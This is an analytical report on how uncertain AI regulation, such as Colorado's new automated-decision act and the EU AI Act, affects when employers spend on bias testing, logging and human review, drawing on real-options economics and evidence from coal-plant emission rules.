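# Waiting for precedents: how uncertain AI regulation and early enforcement affect companies' safety spending

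## Safety spending before the rules are settled

Companies that use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people often have to choose their safeguards before they know what the law will require. Money they spend early may be wasted if legislators change course. Waiting costs less today and lets a company see how regulators and courts treat others first. Economists and legal scholars have studied the same choice in older fields, such as pollution control, workplace safety and finance.

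A hypothetical employer in Denver buys an applicant-screening tool in late 2026. The tool scores each application, and a recruiter interviews the highest-scoring applicants. The employer is considering three safeguards. It could pay a consultant to test for bias by comparing how the tool scores applicants of different races, sexes and ages. It could log every decision, along with the score, the software version and the data used. It could also train someone to reread rejected applications and give that person authority to overrule the score.

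The employer is invented, but real employers face a similar choice. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes companies weighing whether to keep checking their hiring practices for unintentional discrimination. Ending the checks saves money, and labor economists told the reporter that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years.

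When is it rational for such a company to wait, and what changes when a case against another company becomes public? "Rational" here means only that an option has the lowest expected cost to the company, so a rational option can still be illegal or bad for the applicants.

The employer is a deployer, an organization that uses an AI system in its own work or services. The company that develops and supplies the tool is the provider (Colorado law says "developer"). The European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinction. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces the Act's definitions, in which a deployer uses a system "under its authority" and a provider puts one on the market or into service under its own name. Safety investment means spending on testing, monitoring, human review, documentation, incident response and similar controls.

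Some of that spending is irreversible, meaning the company cannot recover it if the control proves unnecessary. An employer cannot get back a consultant's fee for a bias test, whatever the legislature does next, but it can cancel a monthly contract for log storage. Even a company that is certain it will have to pay has a reason to delay, because it can use the money in the meantime. At a yearly discount rate r, a cost C due in n years has a present value of C/(1 + r)ⁿ, so $100,000 due in two years at 8 percent is equivalent to about $85,700 today. Uncertainty adds a separate reason to wait, since the company may never have to pay at all.

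### What the employer does not know

The employer does not know whether a rule will apply to its tool, when the rule will start, what it will require, or whether anyone will enforce it. In practice, one of these questions can be settled while others remain open, so grouping them as "regulatory uncertainty" can obscure their differences.

It can be hard to tell whether a rule applies. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions in employment, lending, housing and several other areas. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of that phrase. Under the stricter reading, a score falls outside the act only if its effect on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the looser one, it may fall outside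 if independent information "played a significantly larger role". If a recruiter glances at a tool's score and then interviews the applicant for an hour, the stricter reading probably covers that use of the tool, but the company could argue that the looser one does not.

The October draft took the looser reading but kept a presumption against the employer. If the recruiter saw the score and the decision agrees with it, the draft presumes that the score influenced the decision, even where the recruiter reached the same view independently. Crenshaw (2026) objects to this presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a filing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, but this will be hard without records, so logging may have some value even for a company that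 believes the act does not cover it.

Duties are also harder to assign when a company buys the tool from someone else. The Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on who should carry a deployer's duties when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result. The answer may also differ between states. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares Colorado's act with California's rules, which start on the same day. California covers a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, so its rules would not apply to the same tool if a recruiter understands the score, weighs it with other relevant information and has authority to decide otherwise. Small companies can also fall outside California's rules, but Colorado has no exemption for size.

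The dates when rules take effect are also uncertain. Colorado postponed an earlier AI act and then replaced it before it took effect, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The new act is due to start on January 1, 2027, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed duties for high-risk systems, a class that includes software that sorts CVs, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

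As for what the rule requires, the act treats the employer's three safeguards very differently:

- Logging is close to a plain duty. A deployer must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance for at least three years after a decision.
- Human review is a qualified duty. A rejected applicant may ask for it, and the deployer must offer it "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define.
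- Bias testing does not appear among the deployer's duties at all. The reason to pay for it has to come from discrimination law, or from concern for the applicants.

The deployer must also tell applicants that it uses such a tool and explain the tool's role within thirty days of rejecting someone. The Colorado General Assembly left the details of that explanation to the attorney general, whose rules are due by January 1, 2027, the day the duties begin.

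Enforcement may be the largest unknown. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the legislature appropriated $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company has sixty days after notice to do so before any action begins. The attorney general has also said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind later decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts penalties at up to $20,000 per violation. If a court counted each missing notice as a separate violation, failing to notify 500 applicants could lead to penalties of up to $10 million.

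Suppose the employer sees an 80 percent chance that the act covers its tool, a 90 percent chance that the act starts on time, a 50 percent chance that the act requires a given control, and a 5 percent chance that the attorney general acts on a violation. If each figure assumes the ones before it, multiplying them gives a 1.8 percent chance of an enforcement action over that control. Raising the last figure to 20 percent makes it 7.2 percent. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a company might care more about a single enforcement case than about another round of drafting.

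### What a precedent can settle

In this report, a precedent is any decision, settlement or order from which other companies can infer what the law requires. Lawyers often reserve the word for the strongest form, court rulings that later courts must follow. A second mover is a company that acts only after seeing how regulators and courts treated others.

Suppose the attorney general penalizes a Colorado bank over its hiring software. The effect on the bank's later conduct is called specific deterrence, and the effect on the Denver employer, which was not penalized, is called general deterrence. The employer is a second mover, and what it can learn from the bank's case depends on how that case ended.

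The employer could learn a good deal from the case about what the act requires, such as how much human review is "commercially reasonable" for a bank of that size. It could also learn whether the act applies to a tool like its own, provided the two companies use their tools in similar ways. It would learn less about enforcement, because one case shows that the attorney general is willing to act but gives little evidence of how often. An enforcement case also reveals little about when the act will take effect, since there can be no violation before the law is in force. But a court ruling that suspended the Colorado act would settle the timing question for everyone, at least for a while.

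Cure periods make it harder for companies to learn from enforcement against others. A company that fixes its violation within sixty days may never appear in a published decision. From January 2028 the attorney general must report on enforcement each year, but the items the Colorado General Assembly listed are counts of actions filed, actions completed, cure periods offered and cure periods missed. Other companies could see how many deployers had received a warning, but not what those deployers had done wrong.

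Legal documents also differ in whom they bind, and companies can go badly astray by treating them alike.

| Form | Whom it binds | What another company can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Everyone within its scope, once it takes effect | The duties, sometimes in words that stay unclear until a regulator or court interprets them |
| Agency guidance | Generally nobody outside the agency | How the agency currently reads the law, which it may later change |
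| Settlement | The parties that agree to it | What conduct drew a complaint and what the company accepted, usually without a judge deciding what the law required |
| Court ruling | The parties, and lower courts too if it comes from a court above them | How a court applied the law to particular facts |

Unlike guidance, formal rules of the kind Colorado is writing bind companies much as a statute does. Court rulings also vary in how much they settle. The law firm Duane Morris notes that a June 2026 decision in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over AI screening tools, came on a motion to dismiss and was not a final ruling on the merits.

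These sources can conflict, as they do in federal discrimination law. Under the theory of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and lacks a legitimate business justification, even if the employer intended no harm. The Supreme Court established the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, issued guidelines on it. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that those guidelines were unconstitutional. The department's acting head said that businesses could now "hire based on performance".

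An employer might cancel its bias tests because of the opinion, but it binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* adds that the opinion changed neither Title VII nor the case law, so applicants can still sue unless courts rule otherwise. Guidance is easier to remove than either of these, and three weeks after the opinion the EEOC rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that courts are unlikely to hear disputes over many of today's decisions before the current president leaves office. A forecast of enforcement that covers only this administration is therefore too short.

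### Postponing safeguards and postponing deployment

The Denver employer can wait in two ways. It can leave the tool switched off until the rules are clear and keep screening applications by hand, or it can start using the tool and put off only the tests, the logs and the human review. Safety spending is zero in both cases, but the second exposes applicants to an untested tool with no human review.

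If 5,000 people apply in a year and the untested tool wrongly rejects 2 percent of them, 100 people lose a fair chance at an interview for each year the employer waits. The employer saves the consultant's fee, but the harm falls on the applicants, most of whom will not know that anything went wrong. According to Recital 13 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13*, an AI system may affect "persons other than the deployer". Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that screening systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

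When an employer postpones both the tool and the safeguards, the burden falls on its recruiters, who spend more hours on hiring, and applicants face no new risk from the software. Postponing doesn't guarantee fairer hiring, because applicants still face any flaws in the old process, including human recruiters' biases. Alternatively, the employer can run the tool on past applications while the rules settle, to learn about its errors without using the scores to make decisions.

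Delay can also have irreversible effects, though they fall on someone else. The employer can still buy a bias test next year, but it cannot easily recreate logs it never kept, and the test will not give this year's rejected applicants the jobs that went to other people.

A company weighs these losses only if the law or the market makes it do so. Colorado's act puts little pressure on companies. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that individuals cannot sue under it, and with a cure period, a company's first violation may cost it little more than the fix. Older discrimination law puts more pressure on them, because the Colorado General Assembly left existing claims in place and compliance with the new act is no defense to them. The legislature also voided contract terms that would make a developer or deployer cover the other's liability for its own discrimination,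 so an employer cannot simply pass its share to the vendor and has a selfish reason to test. Dubravka Tosic, who analyzes data in discrimination cases, told Bloomberg Government that companies defend themselves in litigation with documentation and data.

Waiting to comply can break the law even when it is the cheapest choice. The Colorado duties apply from January 1, 2027, whether or not anyone checks for compliance. Deliberate waiting is riskier because the attorney general need not offer a cure period to a company that knowingly violates the act. If a company compared the penalty with the cost of compliance in an internal memo and chose the penalty, the memo would be evidence of a knowing violation.

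Early spending does not always serve the public either. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advised employers that had prepared for Colorado's earlier act to shift their planning to the new one. The new act dropped the duty to conduct impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). An assessment was still worth having if it uncovered a biased tool, but one written only to satisfy the old act probably helped nobody. Even hiring tools that pass bias audits can discriminate by race and role, according to a Stanford study reported in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). The Denver employer could therefore pay for an audit, pass it, and still turn away the same people.

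## The value of waiting for a single company

Economists study choices like the Denver employer's as "real options". A financial call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that can pay for a project now or later holds something similar, because it can wait to see whether the project becomes more or less valuable. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that a company gives up this option when it invests, since it can no longer respond to later news. The lost option is therefore part of the cost of investing.

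Waiting has this kind of value only if the cost is irreversible, the payoff is uncertain and the company can postpone the investment. If the company could get its money back, it could invest at once and undo the decision later. If it knew the payoff, it would have nothing to learn by waiting, and if it had to invest now or never, investing would not mean giving up the chance to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, which sets out the theory at length, puts irreversibility and continuing uncertainty at the center of investment decisions.

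Pindyck's simplest example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the factory's expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected profit of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is worth $386 today. The extra $86 is the option value of waiting, which is what a company gains by postponing an irreversible cost until it knows more. The firm does better by waiting, even though the expected benefits of building today exceed the cost. The usual textbook advice to invest whenever they do would be right if the firm had to build today or never.

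Pindyck's examples of irreversible spending include steel plants, which can only make steel, and the cost of hiring and training workers. An employer likewise loses the hours it spent training someone to review rejected applications if that person leaves.

### A two-year example

Suppose a large company already uses an AI screening tool and is considering a package of controls. The figures are invented:

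- The controls cost $1,000,000 now and work for two years.
- Without them, the company loses $350,000 a year through bad hires, complaints and repeated work.
- After one year, the company learns whether a strict rule will apply in the second year. The probability of a strict rule, p, is 0.31.
- Complying at that point costs $1,200,000 and prevents the second year's losses. The additional $200,000 is a late-start premium, the extra cost of building controls in a hurry.
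- Defying a strict rule costs $3,000,000, including the second year's losses.
- The discount rate is 10 percent.

Investing now costs $1,000,000, whatever the rule turns out to be. If the company waits, it first bears a year of losses. If the rule is strict, it then complies, because $1,200,000 is less than $3,000,000. If the rule is lax, it does not invest, because the controls would cost far more than the $350,000 they would save. In today's money, waiting costs:

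350,000 + [0.31 × 1,200,000 + 0.69 × 350,000] / 1.1 ≈ $908,000

A company that never invests pays $3,000,000 under a strict rule instead of $1,200,000, so its expected cost is about $1,415,000. Waiting is therefore the cheapest option, by about $92,000 over investing now. A company that compared only "now" with "never" would see that the controls save $415,000 and buy them today, making the same mistake as the widget firm.

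If I is the cost now, K the cost of complying later, L the yearly loss and r the discount rate, then waiting and investing now cost the same when

p = [(1 + r)(I − L) − L] / (K − L)

Here that gives 365,000 / 850,000, or about 0.43. Investing now is the better choice only when p is above that figure. Each percentage point added to p raises the cost of waiting by about $7,700, so a published case that raised the company's estimate from 0.31 to 0.45 would reverse its decision.

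The table varies one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Investing now becomes cheapest if it is | Change needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of controls now | $1,000,000 | below about $908,000 | −9% |
| Yearly losses prevented | $350,000 | above about $407,000 | +16% |
| Cost of complying later | $1,200,000 | above about $1,527,000 | +27% |
| Probability of a strict rule | 0.31 | above about 0.43 | +39% |
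| Discount rate | 10% | never, at any rate of zero or more | none |
| Cost of defying the rule | $3,000,000 | never | none |

In practice, p and the yearly loss probably decide most cases because both are uncertain. One competent lawyer could easily put p at 0.2 and another at 0.6, and the yearly loss is hard to estimate before anyone has tested the tool. The price of the controls matters most in percentage terms, but a company can ask a vendor for a quote. The discount rate hardly matters, since waiting is the cheapest choice both at a rate of zero, where it costs $963,500, and at 20 percent, where it costs about $861,000.

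The cost of defiance has no effect on timing as long as it exceeds $1,200,000, the cost of complying late. Below that, a company that cares only about cost will break the rule. Suppose a violation could bring $10,000,000 in penalties but the chance of enforcement is 5 percent. Defying the rule then has an expected cost of $850,000, made up of $500,000 in penalties and $350,000 in losses, so it is cheaper than complying late. Investing now would be cheapest only if p exceeded 0.73. The chance of enforcement would have to exceed 8.5 percent before complying late became cheaper than defying.

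The result also depends on how long the controls last, which the table doesn't show. If they last for a third year and the yearly losses continue, waiting costs about $1,107,000 and investing now is the better choice, with p still at 0.31. A company that looks only two years ahead can therefore decide to wait when investing would be better for it in the longer term.

The advantage of waiting also depends on the spending being hard to reverse. It would disappear if the company could recover about $497,000 of its $1 million after learning that the rule was lax. The example also treats the controls as a single package, although a company might be able to start logging now and postpone the rest.

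### Why only bad news counts

According to Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (a 1980 working paper, published in 1983), a company should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance of learning from later news that the investment was a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

The two-year example fits this rule. If the company were certain to build the controls next year, delay would cost it about $441,000. That is $350,000 in losses plus the extra $91,000 from paying $1,200,000 in a year (about $1,091,000 in today's money) instead of $1,000,000 now. Waiting also lets the company skip the controls if the rule is lax. It would then save $1,200,000 and bear $350,000 in losses, a gain worth about $773,000 today. The chance of a lax rule is 69 percent, so this option is worth about $533,000. That exceeds the cost of delay by $92,000, the same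 margin as before.

If a company has already spent a million dollars on controls, a lax rule is bad news because the spending avoided much smaller losses. A strict rule is good news for the investment. According to Bernanke's "bad news principle", the decision to invest today depends, given what the project earns now, on how bad the bad news might be and not on how good the good news might be.

Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why the size of a possible gain does not affect the choice between investing now and waiting, even though a large gain seems like a reason to invest. Once good news arrives, a firm that has already invested and a firm that waited for the news collect the same profits from then on. They differ only in what happens before that point. The early firm collects whatever the project earns in the meantime, while the late one postpones the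 cost or avoids it altogether.

In the example, both the early and the late company have controls by the time a strict rule applies, so neither pays a penalty. Raising the cost of defiance from $3,000,000 to $30,000,000 therefore gives the company no extra reason to invest early. Maoz similarly shows that regulations that reduce only a firm's highest profits make the investment less valuable but do not change the point at which the firm should enter. On these assumptions, a legislature that wants early spending on safety will gain little by raising a penalty that companies already intend to avoid, and would do better to make the strict rule more certain.

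A company may hold back even when every available investment would make money. Bernanke imagines an energy-importing economy whose suppliers have just formed a cartel. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy, which do very well if the cartel collapses and badly if it survives, or energy-saving machines, which do moderately well either way. Although idle money earns nothing, investors may stop buying machines and wait to see whether the cartel lasts, because they cannot convert one kind of machine into the other. Once the cartel has lasted long enough to seem permanent, they buy energy-saving machines in a burst.

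Companies that must choose between two compliance programs face a similar problem. The risk is greatest for rule-specific controls, which are useful only if one version of the rules is adopted and enforced. For example, companies that wrote impact assessments solely to satisfy Colorado's earlier AI act invested in the wrong program.

### A threshold for payoffs that keep changing

In the two-year example, all the news arrives on one day. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a working paper published in 1986, worked out what to do when the payoff changes continuously. Let V be the present value of a project's benefits and I its cost. They assume that V follows geometric Brownian motion:

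dV = αV dt + σV dz

V grows at an average rate α, with small random shocks (dz) at every moment. The volatility, σ, is roughly the standard deviation of V's yearly percentage change. There is always more news to come, so the company picks a threshold, V*, rather than a date, and invests the first time V reaches it.

Pindyck shows how to find the threshold. While the company waits, its option is worth F(V) = aV^β, where a and β are constants. Two conditions hold at the threshold. First, the option is worth exactly what the company gets by investing, so F(V*) = V* − I. Second, the two values meet smoothly, so F′(V*) = 1. If they met at a kink, the company could do better by investing at a different point. Dividing the first condition by the second gives V*/β = V* − I, which rearranges to:

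V* = β/(β − 1) × I

β depends on the risk-free interest rate r, the volatility σ and the payout rate δ:

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

The payout rate is the share of V that the company forgoes each year it doesn't have the project. For safety controls, this is the value of the losses they would prevent in a year divided by their total value.

If r and δ are both 4 percent and σ is 20 percent, then (r − δ)/σ² is zero and 2r/σ² is 2. So β = 1/2 + √2.25 = 2, and the company should wait to invest until the payoff is twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb is that benefits must be double the cost when they have no expected growth and their variance, σ², equals the interest rate. The right to invest is then worth 25 cents per dollar of cost, even when investing today would only break even.

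The formula gives very different thresholds for other inputs. In the table, r is 4 percent throughout.

| Payout rate δ | Volatility σ | β | Payoff needed per dollar of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 10% | 3.37 | $1.42 |
| 4% | 20% | 2.00 | $2.00 |
| 4% | 30% | 1.57 | $2.76 |
| 8% | 20% | 3.56 | $1.39 |
| 20% | 20% | 9.22 | $1.12 |

The threshold rises with volatility and falls with a higher payout rate. In the last row, a control that prevents losses worth a fifth of its value each year has to be worth only 12 percent more than it costs. Requiring every safety measure to have a payoff of twice its cost would be a mistake.

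The effect of interest rates on the threshold depends on what else stays fixed. Pindyck holds δ constant, so a higher interest rate lowers the present value of the future cost and raises the threshold. McDonald and Siegel hold the growth rate of V constant, so a higher interest rate also increases what the company loses by waiting, and the threshold falls. Starting from the case where β is 2, doubling the interest rate to 8 percent moves the threshold to about 2.8 under Pindyck's assumption and about 1.6 under McDonald and Siegel's.

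### Rules change in jumps

This version of the theory fits laws badly, because a legal duty can stay the same for years and then change overnight rather than drifting a little every day. Most of the news about a legal duty comes from votes, published drafts and court rulings.

A company would probably also struggle to find the inputs. Pindyck's option-pricing method requires an asset whose price moves exactly with V, and nobody trades an asset whose price depends on how strictly Colorado will enforce its AI act. A company can still solve the problem without such an asset, but Pindyck concedes that no theory then gives the correct discount rate.

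A single ratio of payoff to cost can also mislead when the payoff jumps. At the break-even probability of 0.43 in the two-year example, each dollar invested now prevents about $1.70 of expected costs compared with never investing. If defiance cost $30 million, each dollar would prevent about $12. The company would be indifferent between investing now and waiting in both cases, because it never intends to pay the penalty.

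McDonald and Siegel considered one kind of jump, in which the payoff may suddenly fall to zero and stay there. Their formula adds the yearly chance of this event to the discount rate, which lowers the threshold because a company that waits may lose the opportunity. With no expected growth, an interest rate of 4 percent and volatility of 20 percent, a 10 percent yearly chance of collapse reduces the payoff needed from $2.00 per dollar of cost to about $1.46.

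That result applies only imperfectly to compliance, because McDonald and Siegel assume that a firm can collect V as soon as it invests, by selling the project. A company can't sell its compliance program, so if the legislature later repeals the rule, the company bears the loss.

Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, a working paper later published in 1999, went further and argued that policy uncertainty can speed up investment. Tax rates usually stay constant for years and then change by a large amount, so firms' investment decisions depend on how likely they think a jump is. They found that uncertainty about prices slows investment but uncertainty about taxes speeds it up. For example, if firms think the legislature may soon abolish a tax credit for buying equipment, they have a reason to buy while it lasts.

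Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In Stokey's model, a firm knows that a tax reform is coming but does not know the new rate. The firm's best response always includes a period of delay, followed by a burst of investment once it learns the rate. The delay is short if the uncertainty is small, and it does not begin immediately if the reform is far away. Environmental regulation offers some evidence on whether real companies pause like this.

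The two results are compatible because the policies affect firms at different times. A firm receives a purchase credit when it invests and keeps the money even if the legislature later abolishes the credit, so only firms that wait can lose it. Stokey's tax falls on the revenue that the investment later produces, so a firm that has already invested must pay whatever rate is eventually set.

Most compliance spending looks more like Stokey's case. Controls provide their legal benefits over several years, and only if the rule survives, so doubt about its survival is a reason to wait. A temporary subsidy for bias audits, or an amnesty for companies that fixed their systems by a certain date, would be a reason to hurry.

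### When waiting loses

Waiting helps a company only if it learns something useful in time. Suppose the company in the two-year example must decide at the start of the second year, still without knowing whether the strict rule applies to it. Investing in compliance would cost $1,200,000, and not investing would have an expected cost of $1,171,500, so it does not invest. Its total expected cost is $1,415,000, the same as if it had planned never to invest and $415,000 more than if it had invested at the outset.

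Bernanke argues that uncertainty affects the investment decision only if it is likely to shrink soon. Stokey likewise finds that when the date of a reform is random, her result about delay holds only if the reform is likely enough to come soon. These findings weaken a company's case for waiting for courts to explain a phrase such as "commercially reasonable", because a ruling could take years and cure periods make one less likely.

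A company's losses during the delay can also exceed the value of what it learns by waiting. In the example, investing now becomes the cheapest choice once yearly losses exceed about $407,000. That figure includes only the company's own losses, not harm to applicants. If the untested tool also does more than about $57,000 of harm a year to applicants, and the controls would prevent it, waiting is no longer the cheapest choice for the company and applicants combined, even when it is still cheapest for the company.

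The theory that can justify postponing the safeguards can also justify postponing an untested screening tool, if applicants' irreversible losses are counted. McDonald and Siegel open with the example of a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can still build the canal later, but once it has built the canal, it cannot restore the park's ecology. They conclude that the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before construction starts. For applicants, switching on the tool resembles building the canal because it may cause them losses that cannot be undone.

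Some controls take longer to build than the notice a company will get. Suppose the controls take six months and the strict rule applies at once. The late company then spends half the second year in violation, so it bears half of the $3,000,000 on top of the $1,200,000 for the controls. Investing now becomes cheapest once p passes about 0.16 instead of 0.43. The size of the penalty also matters again, because the late company bears part of it under a strict rule. If defiance cost $30,000,000, the break-even probability would be about 0.02. A company should therefore find out how long its controls would take to build before it relies on the bad news principle.

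The price of help may also rise while the company waits. The firm in Stokey's model can delay because no one else can take its projects. If other investors could take them, they would compete to be first and nobody would wait. Reside (2022), in *Real Options*, notes that the standard results also assume that a firm's investment does not affect prices. Neither assumption suits the market for bias auditors or specialist lawyers, who can take on only so many clients. If many companies wait for the same rule, they will all look for help in the same few months. The example assumes a late-start premium of 20 percent, and waiting stops being the cheapest choice once that premium passes about 53 percent.

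Finally, a company cannot treat a law as a future possibility if it already applies to the company. If the strict rule is certain to apply in the second year, p is 1 and waiting costs about $1,441,000. If the rule already applies in the first year, as Title VII does to employers that use screening tools, the company also risks penalties during the delay, and doubts about enforcement do not make the delay lawful.

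## What companies did when environmental rules were in doubt

If the waiting model is right, a company that is unsure about a rule will put off buying expensive equipment it cannot resell, use something cheaper in the meantime, and buy the equipment once the rule is settled. This is hard to test because uncertainty about a rule usually affects a whole industry at once, which leaves no similar companies under a settled rule for comparison.

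### Coal plants waiting for a court

Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, studied a case in which some companies had more reason than others to doubt a new rule. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to cut sulfur dioxide from coal-fired power plants in 28 eastern states. Plants already needed one permit per ton emitted, and from January 2010 those in the covered states would need two. Permits dated 2009 or earlier would still cover a full ton, so a plant that cut emissions early could save its spare permits for the stricter period or sell them.

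Several states and utilities sued, and most of their claims threatened the rule in every covered state. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, which lie on the edge of the covered area, also argued that the EPA should leave them out because their emissions had little effect on the air in other states. A plant in Texas therefore had a better chance of escaping the rule than a plant in Ohio.

A coal plant's irreversible option was to install a scrubber, which removes sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas. Dorsey assumes a capital cost of $319 per kilowatt, or about $160 million for a 500-megawatt plant. A scrubber takes one to two years to install and costs little to run afterwards. The plant could instead buy permits or burn coal with less sulfur. Both options require little money up front and are easy to stop.

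Dorsey compared three groups of generating units before and after the announcement. Emission rates are in pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel burned.

| Location of units | Units | Rate in 2004 | Rate in 2009 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered states that did not seek exclusion | 880 | 1.41 | 1.08 | −0.33 |
| Florida, Minnesota and Texas | 81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 |
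| States outside the rule | 200 | 0.57 | 0.53 | −0.04 |

These averages are weak evidence on their own because units in the three challenging states started from a lower rate and had less to cut. Dorsey therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much each group changed, removing any fixed difference between, say, Texas and Ohio plants. The comparison is still valid only if the groups would have changed by the same amount had the three states not sued.

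On this measure, units in covered states cut their rate by 0.14 more than units outside the rule, but units in the challenging states fell short of that by 0.13. The remaining difference between units in the challenging states and those outside the rule is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so plants with a good chance of escaping the rule behaved much as if it did not exist. When Dorsey matched each of the 81 units to covered units of similar age, starting emissions and access to low-sulfur coal, the shortfall was still about 0.10.

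Two checks count against the possibility that power companies in those three states simply disliked spending on pollution control. Their plants had responded to an earlier round of sulfur limits much as other plants did, and the shortfall also appeared among companies that owned plants both in those states and elsewhere. In a third, less reassuring check, Dorsey kept only states with similar politics, which removed three-quarters of the data. The estimate stayed about the same size but lost statistical significance.

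The plants held back mainly on installing scrubbers, the irreversible option. Among units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the challenging states were 12 percentage points less likely than those in other covered states to install one by 2009, although this result rests on only 54 units. Plants in the challenging states also seem to have switched to lower-sulfur coal, but the evidence for that is weak and disappears in the strictest comparison.

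Companies that could pass on the cost waited less. In Texas, the shortfall was about 0.24 at plants that sold power at market prices and about 0.07 at plants whose prices a regulator set. Regulated utilities are often allowed to earn a return on the money they invest in a scrubber, so they lose less if it proves unnecessary.

### After the ruling

In July 2008 a federal appeals court threw out the whole rule. In December it reinstated the rule while the EPA fixed it, a reversal that the Environmental Defense Fund welcomed in *Court Reinstates Clean Air Interstate Rule*. The court exempted Minnesota but kept Florida and Texas under the rule. In 2010, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than other covered units to install scrubbers. None of the nine Minnesota units that still lacked scrubbers added one in 2010 or 2011. The timing of the Florida and Texas installations fits decisions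 made soon after the ruling, and the pattern resembles the burst of investment that Stokey's model predicts once uncertainty ends.

The estimates above come from an April 2017 draft. Dorsey's published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports the same pattern: less-certain plants reduced pollution by 13 percent less on average, and many of them installed controls after the ruling. But Dorsey's estimate of the added compliance cost fell from $386 million in January 2017 to $252 million in April and $124 million in the published version.

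In the April calculation, Dorsey estimated that plants in Florida and Texas spent $333 million on permits they would not have needed with earlier scrubbers, then subtracted the $81 million that Minnesota plants saved by not building any. This net cost leaves out any savings to Florida and Texas plants from paying for their scrubbers later. It also depends on how the court ruled. If the judges had excused all three states, waiting would have saved money, so the net cost does not show that the plants were wrong to wait.

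The study also does not isolate the option value of waiting. The lawsuit made the rule less likely to apply as well as less certain, and a lower chance of being covered makes a scrubber less attractive even to a company that cannot postpone the decision. Dorsey's results show that companies hold back when they may escape a rule and catch up when they learn they can't, but it is still unclear how much of the delay came from wanting to learn more.

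In 2011 the EPA announced a replacement rule under which the old permits could not be used, which helped to destroy their value, while scrubbers went on removing sulfur. In this report's terms, the saved permits were rule-specific, and the scrubbers came close to being reusable controls, which are useful under any plausible version of the rules. Plants that had not been covered by the first rule had a harder time with the second. Winston & Strawn's *CSAPR's Compliance Timeline Challenges the Utility Industry* warned that those in Kansas, Oklahoma and Nebraska might be unable to meet the new limits at such short notice.

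### Doubt about enforcement and about staying power

In Dorsey's study, the doubt was about whether a rule would cover a plant. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, by Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, examines doubt about enforcement instead. It uses coal generators' decisions to estimate how likely the generators thought it was that the EPA's mercury and air toxics standard would be enforced. By 2014 that estimate had fallen to 43 percent.

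Settling the question early would have raised generators' profits by $1.39 billion, but also the cost of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion. Many of these plants were close to shutting down, and closure is irreversible too, so prolonged doubt pushed some of the dirtiest capacity out of the market, which benefited people downwind. Gowrisankaran and colleagues add that the result would reverse where the irreversible outcome is unlikely. An AI deployer resembles the closing plant if it responds to doubt by switching off an untested tool, but not if it keeps the tool running without safeguards.

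A government's record of reversing regulations also matters. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, examined US states that required utilities to get a share of their electricity from renewable sources. According to Dorsey's summary, these mandates increased investment in renewable generation on average, but by significantly less in states that had reversed regulations before. Past reversals are only a proxy for what investors believed, and states with such a history may differ from the rest in other ways.

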